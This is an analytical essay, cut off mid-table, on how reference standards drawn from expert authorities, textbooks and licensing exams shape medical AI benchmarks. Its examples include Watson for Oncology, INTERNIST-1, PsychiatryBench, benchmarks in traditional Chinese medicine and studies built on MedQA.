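A company may choose a hospital, which then chooses the doctors. A publisher chooses a textbook's authors, and years later a research team chooses the textbook. Most of those choosing rely on signs of expertise that are easy to check, such as job title, years of practice, publications or reputation among colleagues. Few check how well the candidates do on cases with known answers, which takes much more work.

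Some researchers rate an expert's standing with an "expert authority coefficient". In *Adapting the ADAPTE framework for Traditional Chinese Medicine clinical practice guidelines* (2026), it is the average of two scores. One is the expert's familiarity with the subject, up to a maximum of 1. The other depends on the basis for her judgment: practical experience adds 0.3 to 0.5, theoretical analysis adds 0.1 to 0.3, and knowledge from peers and intuition add 0.1 each. The scores depend heavily on self-assessment, and the scale is generous. An expert who picks the lowest grade for every basis still gets 0.6 on the second score. If she also rates her familiarity at 0.8, the second-highest grade, her coefficient is 0.7.

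*Development of a nursing follow-up checklist for adult ECMO-treated discharged patients* (2026) treats an expert authority score above 0.7 as acceptable. All 13 of its experts scored at least 0.8 in both rounds of questions, but despite these high scores they agreed little about the checklist. On a scale from 0 (no consensus) to 1 (complete consensus), their agreement was 0.19 in the first round and 0.23 in the second.

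Researchers have to turn the authorities' views into test answers. An authority can work through the test cases herself or grade other people's answers against her own expectations. Researchers can also extract answers from her books or her patients' records, but then she has never seen the test, and nobody can tell from those sources whether she would have accepted a different answer.

### Whether reputation predicts accuracy

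In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested this in six workshops with 123 experts from fields including medicine, epidemiology and ecology. After brief introductions, the experts privately rated how well they and each of the others would do on questions about their field. They then estimated five to ten quantities whose true values the researchers knew, discussed their estimates and answered again.

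Experts' ratings of themselves closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.94. Experts with more experience also got higher ratings. But the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. The correlation between an expert's rating and the accuracy of their final answers ranged from −0.12 to 0.47, and it was not statistically significant in any workshop.

Reputation may still be weakly linked to accuracy. Five of the six final correlations favoured the better-regarded experts, and the weighted average is about 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.36. Each person answered so few questions that luck strongly affected measured accuracy, which would have hidden part of any real link. Still, a correlation of 0.18 is little help in picking the best two or three people out of 20. The questions also asked for facts, and skill at estimating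 them may differ from skill at treating patients.

Other signs of expertise have a mixed record:

- **Experience and training.** In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* (2025), people with a relevant formal qualification were more accurate, as were people with more confidence in their diagnoses. Work experience made no significant difference.
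- **Title and publications.** *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018) found no clear differences in accuracy by title, age or employer among 76 people answering questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Those who had published at least one report or paper were better at judging how uncertain they were.
- **Specialist knowledge.** In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (2017), researchers forecast whether laboratory findings would hold up when repeated. Their forecasts were no better for the studies on which they were specialists, and may have been slightly worse, partly because they were more optimistic about their own area.

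Differences in experts' performance could also be mostly luck. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) call this the random expert hypothesis, and point out that any method of combining experts that ignores their past performance assumes it. If the hypothesis were true, there would be no lasting group of best experts. Burgman and colleagues did find at least one person in each workshop who was consistently fairly accurate, but peers' ratings could not identify that person. They conclude that the only way to identify such people is to test them.

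### Scoring expertise without an answer key

Testing experts is difficult when nobody knows the right answers. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a way around this in 2003, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index:

$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\text{discrimination}}{\text{inconsistency}}$$

Discrimination is how much a judge's ratings differ between different cases, and inconsistency is how much they differ when she sees the same case again. The idea is that an expert should notice differences between patients and respond to the same patient in the same way.

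There are several ways to measure discrimination and inconsistency. In the example below, three doctors each rate four patients' risk of a heart attack twice, on a scale from 1 to 10. Discrimination is the variance of a doctor's average ratings for the four patients. Inconsistency is the variance between her two ratings of the same patient, averaged over the four patients.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Patient 4 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
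|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr A | 2, 3 | 5, 5 | 7, 6 | 9, 9 | 7.4 | 0.25 | 30 |
| Dr B | 4, 6 | 5, 7 | 6, 4 | 7, 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Dr C | 9, 8 | 6, 6 | 4, 5 | 2, 2 | 7.4 | 0.25 | 30 |

Dr B's ratings of the same patient vary more than her ratings of different patients, which is a good reason not to build a reference standard on them. Dr C's ratings are the reverse of Dr A's, so at least one of them is badly wrong about who is at risk. This index does not penalize consistent mistakes, so the two doctors have the same score, and a doctor who rated patients by their height would also score very well.

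The index is even less useful for comparing doctors with software. A program that always gives the same answer to the same case has zero inconsistency, so its score is infinite as long as it rates some patients differently from others.

In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins tested the index on qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students, who rated the risk in flying scenarios. The three groups' scores did not differ significantly, and flight experience was unrelated to the score. Perhaps experience doesn't improve this kind of judgment, or perhaps the index doesn't detect the improvement. Researchers would need to know how risky the scenarios really were to find out which.

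### Watson for Oncology

A few authorities shaped the whole of IBM's Watson for Oncology. After IBM made a deal with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York in 2012, the center's doctors taught the program which treatments to recommend. The program searched the medical literature only to find studies that supported its recommendations.

Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the news outlet STAT, describes a training session on bladder cancer. Three oncologists and a team of IBM engineers decided which treatments Watson should show in green (recommended), orange (an alternative) or red (not recommended). For patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, the oncologists had very little evidence but still had to choose a colour. Andrew Seidman, one of the hospital's lead trainers,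 called the result "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that vast experience is the next best thing to randomised trials.

A year later, STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) reported on two presentations by IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer. According to the presentations, only one or two doctors had trained the program for each type of cancer. They had used "synthetic" cases, meaning patients they had made up, ranging from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. In one example, the program recommended that a man with severe bleeding take a drug that can cause fatal bleeding.

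The hospital replied that it believed this recommendation came from a system test and had not gone to a real patient. STAT found no mention of harm to patients in the documents. The hospital also said that IBM had started with historical cases and then switched to invented ones, because standards of care change too fast for old records to reflect them. That is reasonable, since a 2009 record shows what doctors thought best in 2009. But an invented patient has no outcome, so nobody can check whether the recommended treatment would have worked.

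IBM's *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson*, a company article from 2017, gives most of these rates of agreement with local doctors:

| Hospital | Cancer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Manipal, Bangalore | Lung | 96% |
| Manipal, Bangalore | Rectal | 93% |
| Manipal, Bangalore | Breast | 90% |
| Bumrungrad, Bangkok | All cases | 83% |
| Manipal, Bangalore | Colon | 81% |
| Gil Medical Center, Incheon | High-risk colon | 73% |
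| Gil Medical Center, Incheon | Some gastric cancers | 49% |
| Rigshospitalet, Copenhagen | 31 test cases | About a third |

The Danish figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 19% to 50%. It also depends on what counts as agreement. About a third of the program's recommendations matched Danish practice, another third were somewhat similar, and the rest were completely different. Counting the somewhat similar ones as agreement would double the figure.

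The doctors and IBM offered several explanations for the low figures. IBM attributed the gastric cancer result to differences in guidelines and available drugs. Researchers in South Korea reported that the national insurance system did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. The Danish oncologists thought the program gave American studies too much weight. Hospitals also used different versions of the program, so some of the variation may come from the software.

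Each figure compares two groups of doctors, those in New York who trained Watson and those at the local hospital. Low agreement could mean that the two groups practise differently or that Watson was badly trained. IBM could have found out which by asking the New York doctors to choose treatments for the 31 Danish cases on paper. If their choices had matched Watson's, the low agreement would have come from a difference in practice; otherwise, the training would have been at fault.

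Near-perfect agreement can be just as hard to interpret. Scientific American reports that doctors at a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists followed Watson's suggestions almost every time. This isn't evidence that the suggestions were good, because the doctors had little specialist knowledge to judge them by. The program may still have helped those patients, who would otherwise have depended on a generalist's judgment alone.

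### INTERNIST-1

INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program built at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1970s, relied even more heavily on one person. Its knowledge came largely from Jack Myers, an eminent specialist in internal medicine. The program listed findings for each of about 500 diseases, with one number for how strongly each finding suggested the disease and another for how often patients with the disease had it.

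In 1982, Randolph Miller, Harry Pople and Myers himself published a test of the program in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used 19 of the Massachusetts General Hospital case conferences, a series that Dr. CaBot's developers also used later. The patients had 43 diagnoses in total.

| | Correct diagnoses (of 43) | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| INTERNIST-1 | 25 | 18 |
| Treating clinicians | 28 | 15 |
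| Case discussants | 35 | 8 |

The researchers concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use. Among other faults, it could not reason about anatomy or the order of events, and it could not explain its conclusions.

They could reach that verdict because the program's knowledge came from Myers, while the test's answers were the hospital's final diagnoses. If Myers's opinion had been the standard, any mistake he had passed on to the program would have counted as correct.

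The test also gives a rough idea of how accurate a reference standard based on eminent doctors' opinions would be. The invited discussants missed 8 of the 43 diagnoses, or 19%. They did better than the treating clinicians, so choosing eminent doctors may have helped. But if their opinions had been the standard, a program would have lost credit for getting any of those eight diagnoses right.

### Textbooks as authorities: PsychiatryBench

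Psychiatry has few laboratory tests that can settle a diagnosis, so researchers often have to rely on expert opinion. Fouda, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *PsychiatryBench*, took theirs from 13 textbooks and casebooks. They extracted cases and questions by hand, removed unclear or repetitive ones, and kept the books' answers as the reference standard. The result is 5,188 items in eleven kinds of task, from diagnosis to long-term treatment. (That total includes 277 sets of matching questions both whole and split into 1,037 separate items.)

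Almost two-thirds of the items are exam-style questions with fixed answers. For most of the others, the model writes a free answer, and the language model Llama 3 70B rates its similarity to the book's answer from 0 to 100. GPT-5 had the highest average across all tasks, 84.5. Its score of 88.2 for diagnosis is an average similarity to what the books' authors wrote, not the percentage of diagnoses it got right.

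Fouda and colleagues acknowledge that textbook cases are tidier than real ones and over-represent rare or classic conditions. They also acknowledge that their books are mostly Western, especially American, while people in different cultures describe mental distress differently and may need different treatment. A model could therefore do well on PsychiatryBench but give poor advice in a clinic in Cairo, where most of the researchers work.

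The judge was also one of the 15 models in the comparison, which could have given it an advantage. It finished twelfth, so any advantage was too small to put it near the top. But no panel of psychiatrists checked the judge's ratings at full scale, and a language model may miss a clinically important difference between two similar answers.

### Traditional Chinese medicine

Practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine classify a patient's symptoms into a pattern, or "syndrome", and prescribe a combination of herbs for it. Two practitioners can reasonably prescribe different combinations for the same patient. Two 2026 studies use expert practitioners as the standard in different ways and give very different impressions of how good the models are.

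Hua, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Lingdan-V2*, compared models' prescriptions with the ones that physicians had recorded. If $m$ is the number of herbs that the two prescriptions share, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{n_{\text{model}} + n_{\text{physician}}}$$

where the numbers below the line are the lengths of the two prescriptions. If the model lists 10 herbs, the physician lists 12 and they share 6, the score is 12/22, or 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. An equally good substitute for one of the physician's herbs earns nothing.

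The largest Lingdan-V2 model scored 37.0 on a public benchmark and 52.8 on 4,348 private cases of digestive disease. Its final stage of training rewarded it for this same overlap, and before that stage it scored 35.1 on the private cases. The share of its herbs that the physician also prescribed barely changed, from 52.0% to 51.8%, but the share of the physician's herbs that it included rose from 27.1% to 55.4%. These figures imply that the model had been listing about half as many herbs as the physicians and learned to list about as many, which accounts for much of the improvement.

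Hua and colleagues also varied how many physicians supplied the training prescriptions. The model's reward improved most with one physician, a little less with five, and less again with 10 and 20. They attribute this to physicians treating similar patients differently, which makes the reward inconsistent. A single physician's prescriptions give a model a clearer target, but the experiment can't show whether they are better than the other 19 physicians'.

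In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) had five senior specialists grade answers from 16 models and 60 physicians on 60 real cases. The specialists did not know who had written each answer. They gave up to five points on each of nine aspects, with higher marks for answers closer to what experts would expect and to real practice. DeepSeek-R1 did best, beating the physicians' average by 0.67 points overall and in 58 of the 60 cases.

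DeepSeek-R1 was also tested in the Lingdan-V2 comparison, where its overlap with the recorded prescriptions was only 32.3. The cases were different, but the same model can look mediocre when scored on reproducing a physician's prescription and excellent when specialists judge its answer. To interpret the 32.3, researchers would also need to know how much two physicians' prescriptions for the same case overlap. The specialists' marks have limits too. Xie and colleagues found that most of the leading models prescribed more herbs and higher total doses than physicians did, and sometimes added diagnoses that were not in the case.

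The five specialists' average marks were fairly reliable, with values from 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but averaging hides some of their disagreement. For the physicians' prescriptions, the reliability of the average was 0.67, which implies only about 0.29 for one specialist's marks. A study graded by just one of these specialists would have had a much weaker basis for comparing physicians. Neither study measured whether the patients got better, so the results show how closely the models follow expert practice in this tradition but not whether the treatments work.

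### Weaknesses and the best defence

Relying on one school of practice favors models that learned from the same school. Taiwan, for instance, uses the same cancer guidelines as the United States, so a doctor there expected Watson's advice to be useful. The advice could look better in Taipei than in Copenhagen without being better for patients.

Authorities' views also go out of date. Mark Kris, the lead Watson trainer at Memorial Sloan Kettering, told STAT that treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had changed within a week of a conference presentation, and that updating the program was a struggle. A model that followed the new guidelines would have scored worse against a reference standard written the month before. The same problem arises more slowly in PsychiatryBench, because some of its books follow the 2013 edition of the American diagnostic manual and others the 2022 revision.

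Famous experts publish a lot, and language models learn from published text. A model may have been trained on the casebook that supplies a test's answers, a problem known as contamination. It could then reproduce the expert's conclusion without being able to work it out for a new patient. Choosing a more eminent authority may increase this risk. Researchers can reduce it by asking the authority to judge new cases she has never written about.

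The named experts may also have helped train the model they evaluate. IBM said that specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering had validated Watson before hospitals used it, but doctors at the same hospital had trained it. They were well placed to notice where the program differed from their own judgment, but poorly placed to notice where that judgment was wrong. Xie and colleagues had a related conflict of interest, because one of the 16 models was their own. Blind grading by specialists gave some protection against bias, and the team's own model did not rank first.

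The best argument for this design is that sometimes only a few people know enough to set the standard. If 30 patients in the world have a disease and two doctors have treated most of them, 100 general physicians would mostly be guessing. The same is true in the first months of a new epidemic. Seidman made this case for Watson, saying that doctors who rarely see an unusual cancer should be able to draw on the experience of those who have seen thousands of patients.

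The argument is stronger if the few experts could learn from their experience. Burgman and colleagues note that weather forecasters improve with practice because they soon find out whether they were right. A doctor who has followed her patients for years has had some of that feedback, but one who sees each patient only once may have had almost none, however many patients she has seen.

People can also question a named source. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence* (2026), a study of expert reports and testimony in an Australian case, draws on the philosopher Douglas Walton's argument that relying on an expert can be rational if people have the information to ask questions such as whether she is an expert in the field, what her opinion is based on, and whether other experts agree. Naming the authorities only helps if users are told the names. The Danish oncologists could object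 to Watson's preference for American studies because they knew where it came from, but a doctor at a Florida hospital was telling patients that Watson gave them "a worldwide consultation".

### Swapping the authority

The basic check on such a standard is to replace the expert and see whether the conclusion holds. A second expert answers the same cases without seeing the first expert's answers, and the researchers rescore every model against the new answers. The ranking can reverse, as in the example of models X and Y.

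Researchers can change the authority to check the conclusion they want to draw, which may not be a ranking. IBM wrote that Watson agreed with expert physicians around the world "in the vast majority of cases". The Danish pilot in effect changed the authority, and the claim no longer held. A narrower claim, that Watson often agreed with doctors who followed similar guidelines, might have held.

Researchers who already have several experts can use each in turn as the standard without recruiting anyone. *Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance* (2024), a study of diabetes care, scores each physician's comments on the quality of treatment against her colleagues', and scores a computer system the same way. The system's score can then be compared with the physicians' scores, and no single physician is the permanent standard. For a benchmark built from textbooks,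 researchers could report each model's score book by book. If a model led on the American casebooks but not on the British ones, an average over all 13 books would hide the difference.

The second authority should come from a different school of practice and have no stake in the models. Two colleagues from Memorial Sloan Kettering might have given nearly the same answers to the 31 Danish cases, in which case swapping one for the other would not have revealed the problem the doctors in Copenhagen found.

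## What exam-style questions measure

Licensing exams also rely on expert opinion, but their makers try to discard any question whose answer would depend on which expert they asked. This gives exams a more reliable answer key than one expert could write alone, but it also excludes many of the hardest decisions in medicine.

### How a board makes a question

The American Board of Internal Medicine certifies US specialists in that field. ABIM's *Exam Development Process* sets out the main steps:

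1. Committees draw up a blueprint, which fixes the share of questions that each area of medicine gets.
2. Practising doctors write the questions. Most describe a patient and offer several answers, one of which is the best.
3. A separate committee of certified doctors reviews every question and checks that it has only one correct answer.
4. The board pilots the approved questions in real exams, where they don't count and candidates can't tell them apart from the rest.
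5. After each exam, but before releasing the scores, the board looks for questions that have gone wrong. If one no longer has a single best answer, the board leaves it out of the scoring.

For the last step, the board relies on candidates' comments and on statistics. One statistic is discrimination, the correlation between getting a question right and doing well on the whole exam, according to ABIM (2024). Suppose 60% of the weakest candidates choose the official answer but only 30% of the strongest do. The strongest candidates may know something that the question's writers missed, so the committee's chair reviews the question again. *Trusting Your Test Results*, a guide to building medical exams, gives similar advice for questions where a wrong option is nearly as popular as the right one.

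The American Board of Psychiatry and Neurology has much the same routine. Its staff flag problem questions, a committee chair decides whether to delete them, and the board rescores the exam, as a flow chart in ABPN (2019) shows. So even here one expert can make the final decision, but only about whether to drop a question, not about which answer is right. The statistics also wouldn't flag a question if the strongest candidates had all learned the same mistake as the committee.

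The pass mark is also based on a judgment about people. ABIM asks dozens of doctors to imagine a borderline candidate and estimate the chance that this person would answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the average of these estimates, which is 65.3% in the board's made-up example. A model that passes has therefore scored at least as well as experts expect a borderline doctor to score, but passing doesn't show whether it can do the other things that a borderline doctor can do.

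### The questions that never reach the paper

The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which helps write the US licensing exam, gives an example of a good question in its *NBME Item-Writing Guide* (Billings, DeRuchie and colleagues, 2021). A 32-year-old man has grown steadily weaker over four days, ten days after a cold, and has lost his reflexes. The best of the five possible diagnoses is Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. The other four are possible but less likely, and the guide says that "experts would all agree" on this.

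The guide also gives an example of a flawed question, which asks what problems are associated with a hole between the lower chambers of a child's heart. It doesn't give the child's age, how severe the defect is or whether anyone has treated it, so experts would not all agree on the answer. The question's writer would have to add details until only one answer was correct.

Some questions have no single best answer, however much detail is added. For the man with chest pain, "repeat the troponin" would make a good exam answer, but whether to keep him in overnight would not make a good question, because the ten emergency physicians were split. The biopsy questions in the survey of kidney specialists would not work either, because the specialists disagreed about all of them, even though they make these decisions regularly. ABIM also drops a question from scoring when a new guideline leaves it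 without a single best answer, so scores can leave out recent advances. NBME's *Test-Item Writing* tells question writers to avoid "overly complex questions", which is fair to candidates but makes the exam simpler than clinical practice.

An exam and a comparison with Dr A therefore use different kinds of cases. Almost any competent specialist would write nearly the same answer key as Dr A for exam questions, so her own judgment makes a difference mainly on questions that the exam leaves out.

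### Doctors' exam scores and their patients

The best argument for exams is that doctors who score well on them seem to have healthier patients. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) covered 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors and 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the US insurance scheme mainly for older people. It compared doctors who scored in the top and bottom quarters on the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) exam, adjusting for the hospital, the patients and the doctor's experience.

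| Outcome | Average rate | Top quarter compared with bottom quarter (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days | 3.5% | 8.0% lower (3.1% to 13.0%) |
| Readmission within 7 days | 5.6% | 9.3% lower (5.7% to 13.0%) |
| Death within 30 days | 8.8% | 3.5% lower (0.4% to 6.7%) |
| Readmission within 30 days | 16.6% | No association |

An 8% reduction from a rate of 3.5% is about three fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. The 30-day figure is also about three, so the gap seems to open in the first week and then stay the same size.

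The researchers also checked the "milestone" ratings that training programmes give doctors at the end of residency (the hospital training that follows medical school), and these predicted none of the outcomes. Doctors with high overall ratings had a 7-day death rate 2.7% higher than those with low ratings, with a confidence interval from 5.2% lower to 10.6% higher. Even the rating for medical knowledge, which is supposed to measure the same thing as the exam, did not predict outcomes.

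In ABIM's press release *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), Gray says that the findings favour good standardised exams over "subjective judgments of evaluators". Gray works for ABIM, which sells the exam, and the study is observational, so high scorers may differ from low scorers in ways that the adjustments missed. But if ratings by people who had seen these doctors at work didn't identify those whose patients did best, I would be wary of a specialist who judges a model competent after reading 50 of its answers.

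Other studies give more support to supervisors' ratings. *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings* reports that surgeons' ratings in training predicted how their patients fared early in the surgeons' careers. In *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, ratings for professionalism and communication correlated with what patients later said about the doctor. A written exam can't measure much of that. For family medicine, the review *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* found that licensing scores predicted later exam scores but had no relation to milestone ratings, so exams and ratings probably measure different abilities. Ratings can also be unfair. HealthDay's *Milestone Rating System Improved Residency Knowledge Ratings Bias* (2023) reports that residents' knowledge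 ratings were biased against Black, Latino and Asian doctors, and that the bias shrank after programmes adopted the milestone system.

All of this concerns supervisors' overall ratings of a trainee. Dr A's decision about a particular patient is a different kind of judgment, and she could be good at one without being good at the other.

### Why the link may not hold for models

A doctor who knows that troponin takes hours to rise has usually also learned, in the same training, to ask when the pain started and to notice when a patient looks grey. Her score on an exam that tests the knowledge is therefore also some evidence of those other skills. Gray and colleagues compared people who had all been through that training. A model can have the knowledge without the other skills, and *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* argues that there is no compelling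 reason to assume that a human exam works the same way for a model.

Contamination is another difference, and it affects exams as well as casebooks. Hanss, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, gave three OpenAI models 150 questions from a revision book for the psychiatry boards. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 87.3% right. The book had been publicly available online since March 2020, and OpenAI does not disclose its training data, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the correct answers came from memory.

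Researchers can search for signs of memorisation, but finding none doesn't rule it out. In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on 2,000 cases and found no overlap with GPT-4's training data. The detector is usually right when it finds an overlap, but nobody knows how many it misses. Writing new cases is safer, and they did this for 100 of the 2,000.

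### What the answer options give away

Billings and colleagues advise question writers to cover the options and see whether they can still answer the question. If a question passes this test, a well-informed doctor should do nearly as well without the options. Johri and colleagues tested several models, all now very old, without the options.

Some loss is inevitable, because a model can't make lucky guesses without options. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Its score with options is $s = k + (1-k)/4$, so

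$$k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

and $k$ is what it should score without them.

| Model | With four options | Expected without options | Actual without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.0% | 76.0% | 48.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.7% | 54.3% | 37.5% |
| Mistral-v2-7b | 63.7% | 51.6% | 22.2% |
| LLaMA-2-7b | 39.5% | 19.3% | 16.9% |

Lucky guesses explain nearly all of the points that LLaMA-2, the weakest model, lost when the answer options were removed, but only 6 of the 33 points that GPT-4 lost. The options must have helped GPT-4 a lot, perhaps by letting it rule some out or recognise an answer it would not have thought of. Another language model marked the free answers, so strict grading could also account for part of the gap. No doctors took the test without options, so we don't know how many points they would have lost.

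When GPT-4 had to get the facts from a simulated patient, its accuracy fell further, to 62.7% with answer options and 26.4% without them.

Newer evidence suggests that training models to reason helps, but mostly on multiple choice. *MediQAl*, a set of French exam questions, separates those that need several steps of reasoning from those that need only recall or understanding. On questions with one correct option, ordinary models did 5.5 points worse on the reasoning questions than on the others, while models trained to reason did only 2.2 points worse. On open questions, the gap was 7.8 points for ordinary models and 7.3 for the reasoning models, which included OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 from 2025.

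### "None of the other answers"

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) modified 100 questions from MedQA, a popular benchmark made of US licensing-exam questions. They replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of the questions. Six models then answered the original and modified forms of those 68 questions in March and April 2025.

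DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, and OpenAI's o3-mini from 65 to 54. Llama 3.3, which has no special training in reasoning, fell from 55 to 29. The other three models each answered 18 to 25 fewer questions correctly.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues argue that a model that really reasoned about the patient would do equally well on both forms, so the drop points to pattern matching. I think this is partly right. The models evidently relied on seeing a familiar answer, though the two reasoning models did so less. But the new questions are also harder, and they use "none of the above", an option exam writers usually avoid. *'Bare bones' multiple choice question item writing guide* forbids it outright. MITE, which advises medical teachers, calls it a problem in questions of judgment, because choosing it shows only that the candidate knows which answers are wrong.

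The wrong options in a good exam question are often partly right. If Guillain-Barré syndrome is removed from the options for the man with weak limbs, a candidate has to decide whether the next most likely diagnosis is likely enough to choose. The clinician's check should have removed the worst questions of this kind, but a doctor might still get some of the 68 wrong. Without doctors' scores on the new version, we can't tell how much of Llama's 26-question drop is specific to models.

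### Recall and cases in prenatal diagnosis

Other studies leave the exam unchanged and look at which questions models get wrong. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2026) used 125 questions from the exam that Chinese doctors take before they can screen pregnancies by ultrasound. Three models and two doctors, one senior ("chief") and one mid-career ("attending"), answered them in March and April 2026.

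| | Factual recall (21) | Single case questions (20) | Linked questions on one case (47) | Whole exam (125) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief physician | 19 | 19 | 44 | 112 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 12 | 43 | 107 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 14 | 45 | 106 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 19 | 12 | 42 | 105 |
| Attending physician | 19 | 13 | 36 | 100 |

The researchers' conclusion that models know the facts but struggle to reason about cases rests on the 20 single case questions. The attending physician did no better on those than the models did. On the 47 linked questions, which add information as the case unfolds, all three models beat the attending and Grok-4 also beat the chief. Across all 67 case questions, the chief got 63 right, the models between 54 and 59, and the attending 49.

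The paper also reports that the chief scored significantly higher than everyone else on the single case questions. Against Grok-4 that can't be right on an exact test, since a lead of 19 to 14 on the same 20 questions gives a p-value of at least 0.06. The table does show that one very good doctor did better on one type of question than everyone else, including a colleague.

### Scoring the stages of a case separately

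An exam question usually gives all the relevant facts at once. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) released the facts in stages. They took 29 published cases from the *MSD Manual*, a medical reference work, and asked 21 models to list the possible diagnoses (the "differential"), choose tests, name the final diagnosis and plan the treatment. The models ranged from Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

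Mass General Brigham's news release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, reports that every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but failed on the differential more than 80% of the time. The failure rate on differentials depends on the marking. The questions said "select all that apply", and an answer failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. Suppose a list has ten options and a model judges each of them correctly 85% of the time, independently. It will get the whole list right only about 20% of the time ($0.85^{10} \approx 0.20$) and fail the other 80%. In the underlying paper's regression on accuracy, differentials came out about 21 points below final diagnoses, which is a real weakness, though much smaller than the headline suggests.

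The researchers combined the stages into a single score, PrIME-LLM. They plot a model's accuracy in five areas (the four stages plus miscellaneous questions) on the spokes of a chart, join the points, and divide the area inside by the area for a perfect model. If the accuracies are $r_1$ to $r_5$ in order around the chart, this is

$$\frac{r_1r_2 + r_2r_3 + r_3r_4 + r_4r_5 + r_5r_1}{5}$$

A model with 90% accuracy in every area scores 0.81, and one with 80% scores 0.64. Rao and colleagues say the score separates models better than plain accuracy because it runs from 0.64 to 0.78, while accuracy runs from 0.81 to 0.90. Multiplying the accuracies together is enough to produce the wider spread, since squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81. The two measures rank the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.98). The score also depends on which areas are next to each other on the chart,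 and that order has no medical meaning.

In Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026), Marc Succi, the senior researcher, makes a better case for looking at the stages. A model may reach the right diagnosis after ordering needless tests or delaying a stroke patient's care by an hour, and a score for the final answer would not reflect this. He also says that models can't reason from limited information "the way a doctor can", but the study can't support that because no doctors took the test, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. They also left the models' optional reasoning settings off, so the results probably understate what the newer models could do.

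### When a patient does the asking

Exam questions are also already written in medical language. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when ordinary people have to describe the problem. They asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in medical scenarios and say which conditions might be responsible and what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had all agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

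The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches. The trial ran from August to October 2024.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
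| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and did worse at naming conditions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, down from 95% when they had the full scenario, because users often left out details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the scenario. Users also left about half of the relevant suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, most of them wrong, and users weren't good at telling which to keep.

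Exam scores predicted this poorly. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on them while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Using a language model to play the patient didn't predict users' results much better. The simulated patients did better than real people, and their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to real people's success.

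All three models are old. The researchers expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether real users would benefit. A model that asked good questions might recover much of what users leave out, but an exam score wouldn't show whether it does.

### Checking an exam against hospital records

*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* also shows how researchers could check an exam against real patients. Ahmed Alaa and his co-authors matched each MedQA question with ten of a large hospital's notes in which the doctor's plan included the same drug or diagnosis. They then compared how models did on the questions and on the real patients. The table shows four of the seven models with full results. I calculated the last column from the other three.

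| Model | MedQA | Real patients | Real patients, if the exam answer was right | Real patients, if the exam answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
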